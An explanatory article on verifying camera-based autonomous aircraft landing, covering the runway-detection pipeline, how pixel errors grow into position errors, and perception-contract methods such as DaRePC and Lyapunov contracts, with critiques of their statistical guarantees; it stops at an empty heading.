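# Safety assurance of camera-based autonomous aircraft landing: finding the conditions in which touchdown is safe

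## How a camera-based landing works and what makes it safe

Camera-based autonomous landing guides an aircraft to a runway using pictures from an onboard camera instead of radio signals from the ground or satellites. Software finds the runway in each picture, calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's shape, and sends that position to the flight controls. The software nearly always finds the runway with a neural network, a program trained on example images. The network makes errors that vary in size with the aircraft's position, the light and the weather, and these errors affect how the flight controls steer the aircraft. Assuring the safety of such a system means establishing from which starting positions and in which conditions the aircraft reaches the runway safely despite these errors.

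### Automatic landing today

Airliners can already land automatically in fog without a camera. They mainly use the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams that mark a path to the runway. According to *Section 1. Navigation Aids* of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, the localizer transmitter stands at the far end of the runway and marks the centreline out to 18 nautical miles (about 33 km). The glide slope transmitter stands beside the runway, 750 to 1,250 feet in from the approach end, and sends up a beam 1.4 degrees thick, normally at 3 degrees above the horizontal. A receiver measures the aircraft's deviation from each beam, and the autopilot steers to bring both to zero.

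How low a crew may follow the beams without seeing the runway depends on the equipment on the ground and on board. In Category I, the ordinary grade, a crew that cannot see the runway by 200 feet must climb away. Category II lowers that height to 100 feet, and the top grade of Category III has no minimum height or visibility. Even in this mature system, vehicles and other aircraft near the antennas distort the beams, and controllers keep those areas clear only in poor weather. A crew that wants to land automatically in good weather should tell the controllers, who may reply that they are not protecting the areas.

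Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft land when pilots can't see the runway* lists other instruments that work alongside the ILS, including satellite receivers, inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movement without outside signals, and a radar altimeter, which measures height by timing a radio echo off the ground. The altimeter matters most in the flare, when the aircraft slows its descent just before touchdown. Some airports also run a ground-based augmentation system, a station that makes satellite positioning accurate enough for precision approaches. The aircraft carries spare computers, receivers and power supplies, and the pilots watch throughout and can take over.

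### Why add a camera

Only a limited number of runways have the instrument landing system (ILS) that airliners need for automatic landing, according to the trade publication AIN (2019). Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that the company is researching vision-based landing because an aircraft meant to land almost anywhere cannot depend on navigation equipment at every airport.

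Satellite guidance needs much less ground equipment, but its signals are easy to disrupt. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, Hunt (2026) writes that the signals are very weak after travelling more than 20,000 km, and cites a researcher's estimate that interference affects around 900 flights a day. Jamming drowns out the signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a false one, which can shift the aircraft's position on the cockpit map by miles or set off a terrain warning at a safe height.

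In November 2026, around fifty aircraft over the Netherlands had their satellite signals disrupted for about twenty minutes, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Seven were bound for Amsterdam's Schiphol airport and landed safely with extra instructions from controllers, as Up in the Sky's *KLM-piloot meldt gps-storing tijdens nadering Schiphol* (2026) reports. A smaller airport may offer fewer alternatives to satellite guidance. Undark's *GPS Is Vulnerable. New Technology May Be Required* (2025) describes a Widerøe flight that tried to land at Vardø, in the far north-east of Norway, in September 2025. The cloud was low and jamming had disabled satellite guidance, so the crew diverted to another town.

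A camera would probably not have rescued that landing, because cloud that hides a runway from the pilots also hides it from an ordinary camera. The Swiss company Daedalean built a camera-based landing system and tested it with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) restricts the system to daylight and at least 4 km of visibility. Such a system can therefore replace a lost satellite signal only in clear weather. That is still useful, because by the figures the paper cites, 41 percent of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing, and more than 90 percent of accidents happen in weather good enough to fly by eye.

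### From picture to position

The perception pipeline is the whole chain that turns a camera image into an estimate of the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway. It commonly has three stages. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a public collection of runway images, takes this architecture directly from Daedalean's.

The first stage finds the runway. Daedalean's camera takes six 12.3-megapixel pictures a second. A detector network draws a tight box around any runway in view, and a conventional tracking program follows the box from frame to frame. The software enlarges the box to three times its size, crops the picture to it and resizes the crop to 128 by 128 pixels. The later stages depend on this crop, so if the box holds a taxiway, they will measure the taxiway instead of the runway.

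A second network processes only the crop and locates keypoints, which are runway features with known real-world positions, usually the four corners. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. For each corner, the network produces a coarse grid of scores. The software converts the scores to weights that add up to one and uses them to average the grid positions. Because the average can fall between grid cells, the estimated corner position can have a resolution finer than one pixel.

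Corners are the common choice, but trees can hide them, they drop out of view once the aircraft has crossed the threshold (the near end of the runway), and a small error in one corner can cause a large error in the estimated height. Daedalean's second network therefore returns six numbers that describe the runway's outline as a whole, including the position of the point where its two long sides would meet if extended to the horizon.

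The third stage needs no learning. It is geometry, and it starts from the pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which every ray of light passes through one point. Measure $Z$ forward from that point along the line of sight, $X$ to the right and $Y$ downward, all in metres. A point at $(X, Y, Z)$ then appears in the image at

$$u = u_0 + f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad v = v_0 + f\,\frac{Y}{Z},$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical pixel coordinates, $(u_0, v_0)$ is the centre of the image and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. For an image $N$ pixels wide with a field of view $\alpha$, the focal length is $f = (N/2)/\tan(\alpha/2)$. The division by $Z$ is what makes distant things small.

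The database gives runway corners in ground coordinates, which must be converted to camera coordinates before the pinhole formula can be used. If keypoint $i$ has ground coordinates $\xi_i$, the camera is at position $p$, and the rotation $R$ turns ground directions into camera directions, then the keypoint's camera coordinates are $R(\xi_i - p)$. The pinhole formula turns these into a pixel position, $\mathrm{project}_{\mathcal C}(\xi_i, (p, R))$, where $\mathcal C$ stands for the camera parameters $f$, $u_0$ and $v_0$.

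Perspective-n-point (PnP) runs this calculation backwards. The network has reported image positions $y_1, \dots, y_K$ for $K$ keypoints, and the task is to find the pose that best explains them. Valentin and colleagues write it as a least-squares problem:

$$(\hat p, \hat R) = \arg\min_{(p,R)} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left\lVert y_i - \mathrm{project}_{\mathcal C}(\xi_i, (p, R)) \right\rVert_2^2 .$$

The solver tries a pose, computes where the runway corners would appear from there, and adjusts the pose to minimize the sum of the squared gaps between those positions and the network's predictions. A pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for rotation, while four corners supply eight measurements, so a real set of corners will seldom fit any pose exactly. If the network also reports an uncertainty for each corner, dividing each gap by its uncertainty gives the less certain corners less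 weight. Standard solvers work well when the aircraft is at least 1 degree above the ground as seen from the runway. Below that angle, the runway looks so thin in the image that tiny pixel errors cause large changes in the estimated pose.

A single camera cannot measure size. A runway 45 m wide seen from 6 km looks the same as one half as wide and half as long seen from 3 km at half the height. The system therefore needs the runway's known dimensions to work out its distance, and these can be wrong. Balduzzi and colleagues report that on a test flight in Florida in March 2021, the runway width in Daedalean's database was slightly off, so the system estimated that the aircraft was slightly closer to the runway and slightly lower than it really was. The estimated glide slope angle still stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite track. A wrong width scales every distance by the same factor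 but leaves the angles unchanged, so the system cannot detect the error from the image alone.

Daedalean's pipeline ends with a Kalman filter, a standard method that blends each new estimate with a prediction based on the aircraft's recent motion. The filter smooths out noise that varies from frame to frame, but persistent errors are much harder for it to remove.

### What one pixel costs

Some numbers help here. The images in LARD 2.0 are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, so the focal length is 512 divided by the tangent of 30 degrees, or about 887 pixels. A runway of width $W$ seen from straight ahead at distance $Z$ spans $w = fW/Z$ pixels. Judging distance from width alone means turning that round, $Z = fW/w$, and a small error $\delta w$ in the measured width then shifts the distance by about

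$$\delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2}{fW}\,\delta w .$$

The table shows this calculation for a runway 45 m wide. The first and last distances are the ends of the approach that LARD 2.0 covers. The last column shows the sideways position error when the whole runway outline shifts by one pixel and the aircraft's heading is known exactly.

| Distance to runway | Width in the image | Distance error from one pixel of width | Sideways error from one pixel of shift |
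|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 m | 6.7 pixels | about 900 m | 6.8 m |
| 2,300 m | 17 pixels | 133 m | 2.6 m |
| 280 m | 143 pixels | 2 m | 0.3 m |

Distance is by far the least accurate part of the estimate. Its error grows with the square of the range, while the sideways error grows only in proportion to the range. The ratio of the distance error to the sideways error is $Z/W$, the range divided by the runway width, which is 133 at 6,000 m. At that range the square rule is only approximate, because overestimates are larger than underestimates. Measuring the runway one pixel too narrow gives a distance of about 7,060 m, and measuring it one pixel too wide gives about 5,220 m.

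Real estimators do better than this because they also use the runway's length, and often other sensors. The length helps only a little. From 6,000 m out on a 3 degree path, a runway 3,000 m long is only about 15 pixels tall in the image. If inertial sensors supply the camera's tilt perfectly, the image rows of the runway's near and far ends give a second estimate of distance, but a one-pixel error in the far end changes that estimate by nearly 600 m.

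Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, note that the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in a typical image and that errors above two pixels can mean errors of hundreds of metres in the pose, particularly along the track. This agrees with the example above, where a two-pixel error in width leads to an error of about 270 m at 2,300 m. But Balduzzi and colleagues found that within 1 km, with the aircraft lined up with the runway, their estimates of distance, height and glide slope were very robust to errors in the network's six outputs. Using a camera with more pixels across the same field of view also reduces the errors proportionally, so 4,096 pixels instead of 1,024 would cut every error in the table to a quarter.

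### The estimate steers the aircraft

If the pipeline only drove a display, one could study its errors image by image. In an automatic landing the estimate goes to the controller, the controller moves the aircraft, and the camera takes its next picture from wherever the aircraft has gone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, capture the loop in one line:

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; o(x_t, e)\big).$$

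Here $x_t$ is the aircraft's state at time step $t$, $e$ is the environment, and $o$, the observer, is the whole perception pipeline, which turns a state and an environment into an estimate. The function $f$, which no longer denotes focal length, combines the controller with the physics of the aircraft. It takes both the true state and the estimate as inputs because the aircraft's motion depends on its true state, while the controller responds to the estimate.

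Their example is AutoLand, a simulated landing system studied at the University of Illinois and unrelated to commercial products with similar names. Its controller follows a reference path that begins 2,300 m from touchdown at a height of 120 m and descends at 3 degrees, at a constant 10 metres per second. It sets the rate of turn by the rule

$$\beta = \psi_e + v_r\,(0.01\,y_e + 0.01 \sin \psi_e),$$

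where $\psi_e$ is the heading error, $y_e$ the sideways error and $v_r$ the reference speed, with both errors worked out from the estimate. Suppose the aircraft is exactly on the centreline, pointing the right way, and the estimate places it 1 m to the left. The rule then commands a turn to the right of 0.1 radians per second, nearly 6 degrees per second, and the next picture comes from an aircraft that has begun to turn away from a line it was already on.

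If the pipeline always places the aircraft 1 m too far left, the aircraft settles on a track 1 m to the right of the centreline and lands there, which hardly matters on a 45 m runway. But the network's error changes with the view. Over part of the approach, the estimate might even shift left as the aircraft drifts right, and each correction would then push the aircraft further off. The average error over a set of test images does not distinguish a constant error from this kind, which may take the aircraft off the runway.

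Errors in distance act more slowly. A distance error of 133 m changes the AutoLand controller's target speed by about 1.3 m/s, and the controller adjusts to that target gradually. How harmful an error is therefore depends on the controller as well as the camera.

### Where a landing counts as safe

The equation separates the aircraft's state from its environment, both of which affect the image. The state describes the aircraft's motion. In AutoLand, it has six variables: three for position, plus heading, pitch and speed. The camera estimates all of them except speed. The environment is everything outside the aircraft that changes the image but not the state, such as ambient light, the angle of the sun, fog or snow. Wind belongs to neither category because it moves the aircraft but doesn't directly change the image, and AutoLand's equations of motion have no term for it.

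The distinction between state and environment matters because the controller can correct the aircraft's state but cannot change environmental conditions such as the sun's angle. In the Illinois formulation, the aircraft passes through thousands of states during a single landing while the environment stays fixed. The search for safe conditions starts from the nominal environment, a reference condition in which the system works from at least one starting state. For AutoLand, this is full ambient light with the sun at an angle of zero to the runway.

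An approach counts as safe only while the aircraft stays inside the requirement region, a set of states that narrows towards the runway. Li and colleagues build this region from a sequence of shrinking rectangles. An aircraft that leaves it has to break off the landing and climb away, a missed approach that is expensive but not a crash. The errors in the table above also shrink towards the runway, so safety depends largely on whether, with the controller in the loop, they shrink fast enough to keep the aircraft inside the region.

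A safe envelope is the set of starting states and environments for which someone has shown, by a stated method, that the landing stays in the requirement region. For a set of starting states $X_0$, a set of environments $E$ and a requirement region $\mathcal R$, the pair $(X_0, E)$ lies in the envelope if, for every start $x_0$ in $X_0$ and every $e$ in $E$, the state $x_t$ is in $\mathcal R$ at every step $t$. A single combination of starting position and sunlight that takes the aircraft outside $\mathcal R$ makes the claim false. The method matters as much as the set, because thirty successful simulations and a mathematical proof might produce the same envelope but deserve very different degrees of trust.

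The envelope differs from the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which a system is declared fit to operate. Daedalean's ODD, for example, requires daylight with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon, visibility above 4 km, a hard runway with markings clear of snow, a distance of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles from the threshold, and an approach angle between 2.5 and 8 degrees. Engineers define an ODD at the design stage, then build and test towards it. They find the envelope afterwards, and it may be smaller than the ODD or have holes in it. Where the ODD extends beyond the envelope, the system has been declared fit to operate in conditions where the evidence doesn't show that it is safe.

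### A network without a specification

Aviation engineers normally assure a system part by part, checking each part against a specification that states what it must do for every permitted input. Most of the landing system fits this pattern. For example, the PnP solver must return the pose with the smallest squared gaps, and the controller must compute the turn rate above. The network is the exception because its behaviour comes from data and no engineer specified it (Valentin and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues also say that in general the observer "has no specifications".

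Nobody can specify in pixels what a runway is. A colour crop of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers. Runways at noon, at dusk, under glare and half hidden by trees all produce different lists, and no one has a rule that picks out exactly those lists and excludes taxiways. If engineers could write such a rule, they might not need a neural network. Airbus gives this sort of difficulty as its reason for using one, since hand-written rules for picking out visual features are too brittle outside controlled settings.

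The projection formula gives the correct corner positions for any image taken from a known pose, but no network matches them exactly, so a usable specification has to say how much error is acceptable. A single pixel tolerance would not work for the whole approach, because a one-pixel error becomes a position error of 900 m at one end and 2 m at the other. How much of that error the landing can absorb depends on the controller and on how tight the requirement region is at that point, so the tolerance has to be derived from the landing as a whole. Li and colleagues derive it as a perception contract, which assigns to each true state a set of allowed estimates, chosen so that an aircraft whose estimates stay within those sets also stays within the requirement region.

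## From sampled errors to a proof about the whole landing

Perception contracts were first used for ground vehicles. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues studied a car that follows its lane by camera and a robot that drives between rows of corn. For each true position, they replaced the camera and network with a set of possible estimates. They fitted the centre of the set to recorded data, made the set as large as the controller could tolerate, and then counted how often the real estimates fell inside it. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues developed the theory in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). The allowed error has to depend on the state, because a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than a car at the edge. Li and colleagues then applied the method to landing,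 where they also had to find the lighting conditions in which it works.

### The two conditions

A contract $M$, which allows the estimates $M(x)$ in true state $x$, has to meet two conditions over a set of states $\tilde X$ and a set of environments $\tilde E$:

- **Conformance:** the pipeline's estimate $o(x,e)$ lies in $M(x)$ for every $x$ in $\tilde X$ and every $e$ in $\tilde E$.
- **Correctness:** an aircraft that starts in $X_0$ and receives any estimate from $M(x_t)$ at each step, including the worst one, stays in the requirement region $\mathcal R$.

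Enlarging $M(x)$ makes it easier for a network to conform but harder for the contract to be correct. If $M(x)$ contains every possible estimate, any network conforms, but no controller could land using such information. A good controller makes the contract correct when $M(x)$ contains only the true pose, but then no network conforms.

Proving correctness involves no images, because $M$ replaces the camera and network. Only the controller and the equations of motion remain, and engineers have decades of methods for analyzing those. The difficulty of dealing with images is confined to conformance. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) stress that a contract relates the estimate to the true state behind the image, rather than relating the network's outputs to its inputs. The pixels don't contain that state, so tools that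 verify networks cannot prove conformance, and engineers have to test it on images whose true pose they know.

A simplified example shows how correctness works. Let $y$ be the aircraft's sideways offset in metres, and suppose the controller removes half of the estimated offset $\hat y_t$ at each step, so $y_{t+1} = y_t - \tfrac12 \hat y_t$. If the estimate is within $r_t$ of the true offset, then $|y_{t+1}| \le \tfrac12 |y_t| + \tfrac12 r_t$. The aircraft starts within 10 m of the centreline, and the requirement region narrows to 8, 6, 5 and 5 m over four steps.

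| Allowed error at each step (m) | Largest possible offset after each step (m) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 7, 5.5, 4.75, 4.4 | Yes |
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 8, 7, 6.5, 6.25 | No, too wide from the second step |
| 6, 4, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4, 2.5 | Yes |

A 6 m error at the start of the landing is harmless if the errors shrink as the aircraft approaches the runway, as a camera's errors do.

### Why the two conditions imply safety

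Let $\mathrm{Reach}_M(t)$ be the reachable set at step $t$, which contains every state the aircraft could be in after starting in $X_0$ and receiving allowed estimates. Correctness means that this set lies inside $\mathcal R$ at every step. Let $x_0, x_1, \dots$ be the states of a real landing in some environment $e$ from $\tilde E$.

At step 0 the aircraft is in $X_0$, which is $\mathrm{Reach}_M(0)$. Suppose it is in $\mathrm{Reach}_M(t)$ at step $t$. By conformance, the pipeline's estimate lies in $M(x_t)$, so

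$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t, o(x_t,e)\big) \in f\big(x_t, M(x_t)\big) \subseteq \mathrm{Reach}_M(t+1).$$

By induction, the real aircraft is in the reachable set at every step, and the reachable set is in $\mathcal R$.

The argument uses conformance at $x_t$, and conformance holds only on $\tilde X$, so Li and colleagues assume that $\tilde X$ contains every state the real aircraft can reach. They argue that this is not circular, even though the proof is supposed to find those states, because $\tilde X$ can be a very crude overestimate, such as a large box of airspace. They then use the contract to prove a much tighter bound.

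The assumption about where the aircraft will go is also unnecessary if $\tilde X$ covers all of $\mathcal R$. By induction, the aircraft is in $\mathrm{Reach}_M(t)$ at step $t$. That set lies in $\mathcal R$ by correctness, and therefore in $\tilde X$, so conformance applies at this step too.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) applies a one-step form of the same idea to cars. From any state in the region, every allowed estimate must lead back into the region. The paper also inverts the contract for use while driving.

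### Learning a contract from samples

LearnContract, the procedure that Li and colleagues use, represents $M(x)$ as a ball with centre $M_c(x)$ and radius $M_r(x)$. It works as follows:

1. Choose a target conformance, a tolerable gap $\varepsilon$ between measured and true conformance, and a failure chance $\delta$. Compute the number of samples $n$ from $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.
2. Draw $n$ pairs of state and environment from a distribution $\mathcal D$ over $\tilde X$ and $\tilde E$, and run the actual pipeline on each.
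3. Fit the centre by ordinary regression of the estimates on the true states. This absorbs consistent bias: if the pipeline places the aircraft 1 m too far left over part of the approach, the centre can move 1 m left there.
4. Measure each estimate's distance $r_i$ from the fitted centre, and fit the radius to these distances by quantile regression.

Ordinary regression finds a typical value, while quantile regression finds a level that a chosen share $\hat q$ of the values stay below. It minimizes

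$$\hat q \sum_{r_i \ge M_r(x_i)} \big(r_i - M_r(x_i)\big) + (1-\hat q) \sum_{r_i < M_r(x_i)} \big(M_r(x_i) - r_i\big).$$

With $\hat q = 0.91$, the penalty is 0.91 for each metre of shortfall and 0.09 for each metre of excess. The penalties balance when 91 of every 100 samples are inside the radius, because widening it slightly then adds $91 \times 0.09$ per metre for the samples inside and removes $9 \times 0.91$ per metre for those outside, and these amounts are equal.

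The remaining question is how far the measured share can stray from the true one. Let $q$ be the true conformance, the probability that a fresh pair from $\mathcal D$ gives an estimate inside the contract. For a fixed contract and $n$ independent samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\Pr(\hat q - q \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ gives the sample size:

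$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a gap of 1% and a failure chance of 0.1%, the required number of samples is $6.908 / 0.0002$, or about 34,500. Li and colleagues rounded this up to 40,000 and required 91% of the samples to conform to claim a true conformance of 90%.

Halving the gap to 0.5% quadruples the required sample to about 138,000, while cutting the failure chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it, to about 69,000. The sample size does not depend on the number of state variables or pixels, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

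### The search for safe conditions

A contract learned over a wide range of light may be too loose to be correct. Li and colleagues' algorithm DaRePC, short for data and requirement guided perception contract, looks for a narrower range that works:

1. Set $\tilde E$ to the full range of environments, learn a contract over it, and put the whole starting set $X_0$ in a queue.
2. Take a set $X_c$ from the queue and compute its reachable set at every step.
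3. If the reachable set lies wholly outside $\mathcal R$ at some step, stop and return $X_c$ and $\tilde E$ as a counterexample.
4. If only part of it lies outside at some step, split $X_c$ in two and put both parts in the queue. Shrink $\tilde E$ around the nominal environment $e_d$ and learn a new contract.
5. If it stays inside $\mathcal R$ throughout, accept $X_c$.
6. When the queue is empty, return the current contract and $\tilde E$.

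The difference between steps 3 and 4 matters because the reachable set is an overestimate. If only part of it lies outside $\mathcal R$, the real aircraft may still be inside, but if all of it lies outside, so does every landing that conforms. Suppose the pipeline in the sideways example always reads 10 to 14 m too high. After three steps, every possible offset lies between −13.5 and −7.5 m, beyond the 5 m limit, so splitting the starting set won't help.

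Step 4 has two remedies because the starting positions may be too spread out or the perception errors too large. DaRePC applies both without diagnosing the cause. All the starting sets share one $\tilde E$, so a problem in one small part of the starting set can make DaRePC discard a range of lighting conditions for every start, even if the others were fine in that light. The discarded conditions have therefore not been proven safe, but they aren't necessarily dangerous.

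DaRePC also leaves a small gap, because it may accept part of the starting set under a contract that it later replaces. The refitted contract doesn't have to lie inside the old one, so the acceptance doesn't automatically carry over to the final contract. This is harmless if the pipeline fully conforms, because the old contract covered a larger set of environments and the proof under it still holds for those starts. Rechecking every accepted part against the final contract would close the gap anyway.

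### When the search ends

Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC always terminates, with either a safe set of environments or a counterexample, under these assumptions:

- The pipeline conforms fully to each contract.
- The contracts converge. As $\tilde E$ shrinks to $e_d$, the set $M(x)$ shrinks to the single estimate $o(x,e_d)$ at every state.
- The computed reachable set shrinks to a single trajectory as the starting set and environment shrink to points.
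- The landing is robustly safe or robustly unsafe. A safe trajectory keeps some distance from the edge of $\mathcal R$, and an unsafe one is clearly outside at some step.

In the proof, repeated splitting and shrinking reduce the reachable set to an arbitrarily thin tube around one trajectory in the nominal environment. A thin enough tube fits inside $\mathcal R$ if the trajectory is safe, and otherwise lies entirely outside $\mathcal R$ at a step where the trajectory is outside. Robustness rules out trajectories that just touch the boundary, for which every tube would be partly inside and partly outside $\mathcal R$ and DaRePC would split forever.

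The theorem does not limit the number of rounds, and it would still hold if $\tilde E$ were only a very small region around the nominal light. Splitting can also be slow, because AutoLand has six state variables and halving the starting set once along each gives 64 pieces.

To test convergence, Li and colleagues took 80,000 samples and compared the contracts after zero, three and six rounds of shrinking. Each contract lay inside the previous one, and the last still contained the estimate from the nominal environment. This is encouraging, but nested sets don't necessarily shrink to a point. For the radius to reach zero, the fitted centre would have to match the network's error at every state in nominal light, which requires a very flexible regression.

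### Ninety percent of frames

The safety proof requires conformance at every step of the landing, but LearnContract provides it only for a chosen percentage of samples. Thirty of Li and colleagues' simulated landings produced about 30,000 data points, or roughly 1,000 frames each. If the frames of a landing were distributed like the samples, a contract with 90% conformance would fail on about 100 of them. A single failure breaks the induction, because the aircraft may then be outside the reachable set and the proof does not guarantee that it will return.

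A single bad estimate usually moves an aircraft very little, and the reachable set has some slack because it assumes the worst allowed estimate at every step. Landings can therefore be safe with only partial conformance, as they were in all thirty simulations. But the pipeline is deterministic and consecutive frames show nearly the same view, so misses tend to come in runs. A run of a hundred misses covers a tenth of the approach and may do harm that a hundred scattered misses might not.

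Raising the percentage is difficult. All 1,000 frames conform with at least 99% probability, whatever the dependence between them, if each frame misses with probability at most 0.001%. A Hoeffding gap of that size would take about 35 billion samples. Counting misses directly takes far fewer. If a fixed contract has no misses in about 691,000 fresh samples, its true miss rate is below 0.001%, again with a failure chance of 0.1%. However, a contract wide enough to have no misses may no longer be correct.

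### Judging a contract on its own training data

Hoeffding's inequality holds for a contract fixed before the samples are drawn, but LearnContract fits the contract to the same samples it uses to measure conformance. A regression flexible enough to pass through every data point would score 100% with a radius of zero, yet could miss almost every new estimate. A simple regression on 40,000 samples overfits far less, but the stated bound doesn't cover it.

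DaRePC adds a second layer of selection. In the landing study, the shrinking step removed environments where the estimates were far from the truth, along with their data. The errors in the remaining samples are small partly because of this selection.

The simplest fix is to test on held-out data. An analyst fits the contract and chooses the environments using one batch, then draws a second batch of about 34,500 samples and counts how many conform. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the contract is fixed before the count. If 91% of the second batch conform, the true rate is at least 90%, with 99.9% confidence. Repeating this check after every round gives more chances of a lucky pass. If the analyst sets a limit of 13 checks beforehand, the total chance of error is at most 1.3%.

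Conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past errors to bound the next one, can also fix the frame-by-frame problem. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) score each whole run by its largest perception error. The bound is the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score among $N$ held-out runs. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $N+1$, so it stays within the bound with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 999 runs and $\alpha = 1\%$, the bound is the 990th smallest score.

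The bound covers every frame of the run at once, however strongly the frames depend on each other. Geng and colleagues use it in a worst-case reachability calculation, so the run stays inside the computed reachable sets with the same probability. To keep the bound tight, they divide the states into regions, each with its own error bound and share of $\alpha$. They tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and on a small racing car with a laser scanner.

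A natural score for a landing contract would be the largest value, over the whole landing, of the estimate's distance from the centre divided by the allowed radius. If the conformal bound on that score is 1.4, every radius has to be multiplied by 1.4 and correctness checked again. As few as 99 held-out landings are enough for a 99% bound, but that 99% is an average over possible sets of held-out landings. With only 99 landings, there is about a 5% chance that the true coverage is below 97%.

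A conformal guarantee covers only 99% of landings drawn from a distribution, whereas the safe envelope defined earlier covers every start and every environment in it. The remaining 1% of landings may all begin in the same part of the envelope, with the same low sun.

### The guarantee belongs to the sampling distribution

Even if every fresh sample conforms, the result measures conformance only under $\mathcal D$. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees make sense only if the sampling distribution stays the same in use. A uniform distribution over a box of airspace differs from the one an aircraft meets as it flies down the glide path, and a simulator's images differ from a real camera's.

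An average can also hide poor performance in some of the sampled conditions. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested TaxiNet, a Boeing network that reads an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. Its accuracy in estimating heading was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones. Accuracy on an equal mixture would be about 73%, which is far from the accuracy in either condition. Watson and colleagues build a separate table of error probabilities for each lighting condition and use these to calculate the chance that the aircraft strays too far. This method gives a probability even when perception is poor, whereas a contract gives no measure of safety if the network fails to meet it.

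Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that nobody had investigated perception contracts under a changed distribution of images. Their method uses data from the original environment to build a model with a range for each error probability. It then uses data from the new environment to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within those ranges. The result is a nested guarantee: with confidence $1-\gamma$ the original model covers the new environment, and if it does, the system is safe with probability at least $1-\beta$.

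That is the right kind of statement for an aircraft arriving at an unfamiliar airport. But in practice, Peper and colleagues summarize the confidence by its median over all states, because states with little data lower the minimum. The median could be high even if the model is wrong for the last 200 m before the runway. They tested the method on Mountain Car and a synthetic example, not on a landing.

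### Proving convergence instead of containment

Reachable sets tend to grow as the calculation steps forward, because each step adds an overestimate. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) avoids the step-by-step calculation. It keeps the conformance condition but replaces the correctness condition with one about a Lyapunov function $V$, a non-negative number that measures how far the system is from where it should be. If $V$ always falls, the system ends up where it should be.

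For AutoLand they use

$$V = \tfrac12 \lVert x_e \rVert^2 + 5\big[(1-\cos\phi_e) + (1-\cos\theta_e) + (1-\cos\psi_e)\big],$$

where $x_e$ is the position error in metres relative to a reference point moving down the glide path, and $\phi_e$, $\theta_e$ and $\psi_e$ are the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. The target is the set where $V \le 6.48$. Since $6.48 = \tfrac12 \times 3.6^2$, an aircraft in the target set is within 3.6 m of the reference point. Correctness now means that outside the target set, $V$ falls whichever allowed estimate the controller receives:

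$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x, \hat y) \le -W(x) \quad \text{for every } \hat y \in M(x),$$

where $f$ is the rate of change of the state and $W$ is positive outside the target.

The sideways example shows how accurate perception must be. Let $V = \tfrac12 y^2$ and let the aircraft move back at a speed proportional to the offset it sees, $\dot y = -k\hat y$. Then $\dot V = -k\,y\,\hat y$, which is negative exactly when the estimate puts the aircraft on the correct side of the centreline. The allowed error must therefore be smaller than the offset everywhere outside the target. This is hard to achieve along the track. By the earlier arithmetic, an error of one pixel in runway width at 2,300 m shifts the estimated distance by 133 m, so a 3.6 m target is not achievable there unless the pipeline measures distance far more accurately. Li, Ji and colleagues acknowledge that perception error can be too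 large for the condition to hold over the whole state space, and they check it only over a region of interest.

Their algorithm, DaReLPC, learns a contract as before and divides the region into a fine grid. CROWN, a tool that bounds a function's output over a range of inputs, then computes an upper bound on $\dot V$ in each cell. If the bound is negative in every cell outside the target, the algorithm returns the contract and the environments. Otherwise it shrinks the environments and tries again. It never splits the starting set or returns a counterexample. Li, Ji and colleagues prove that its output is a valid contract, and that it finds one if the system is stable in the nominal environment. The proof of validity again assumes full conformance, which sampling doesn't provide.

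The convergence proof for AutoLand doesn't show that the aircraft reaches the target before touchdown. $W$ is 0.001 everywhere outside the target, so the proof guarantees only that $V$ falls by 0.001 per second. An aircraft 10 m off the reference with no angle error has $V = 50$, and at that rate it would need about 12 hours to reach the target, but the approach lasts about four minutes. The real aircraft surely converges much faster. A proof with a larger $W$, or one built on the narrowing requirement region, would show that it converges before touchdown.

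### Starting from the controller

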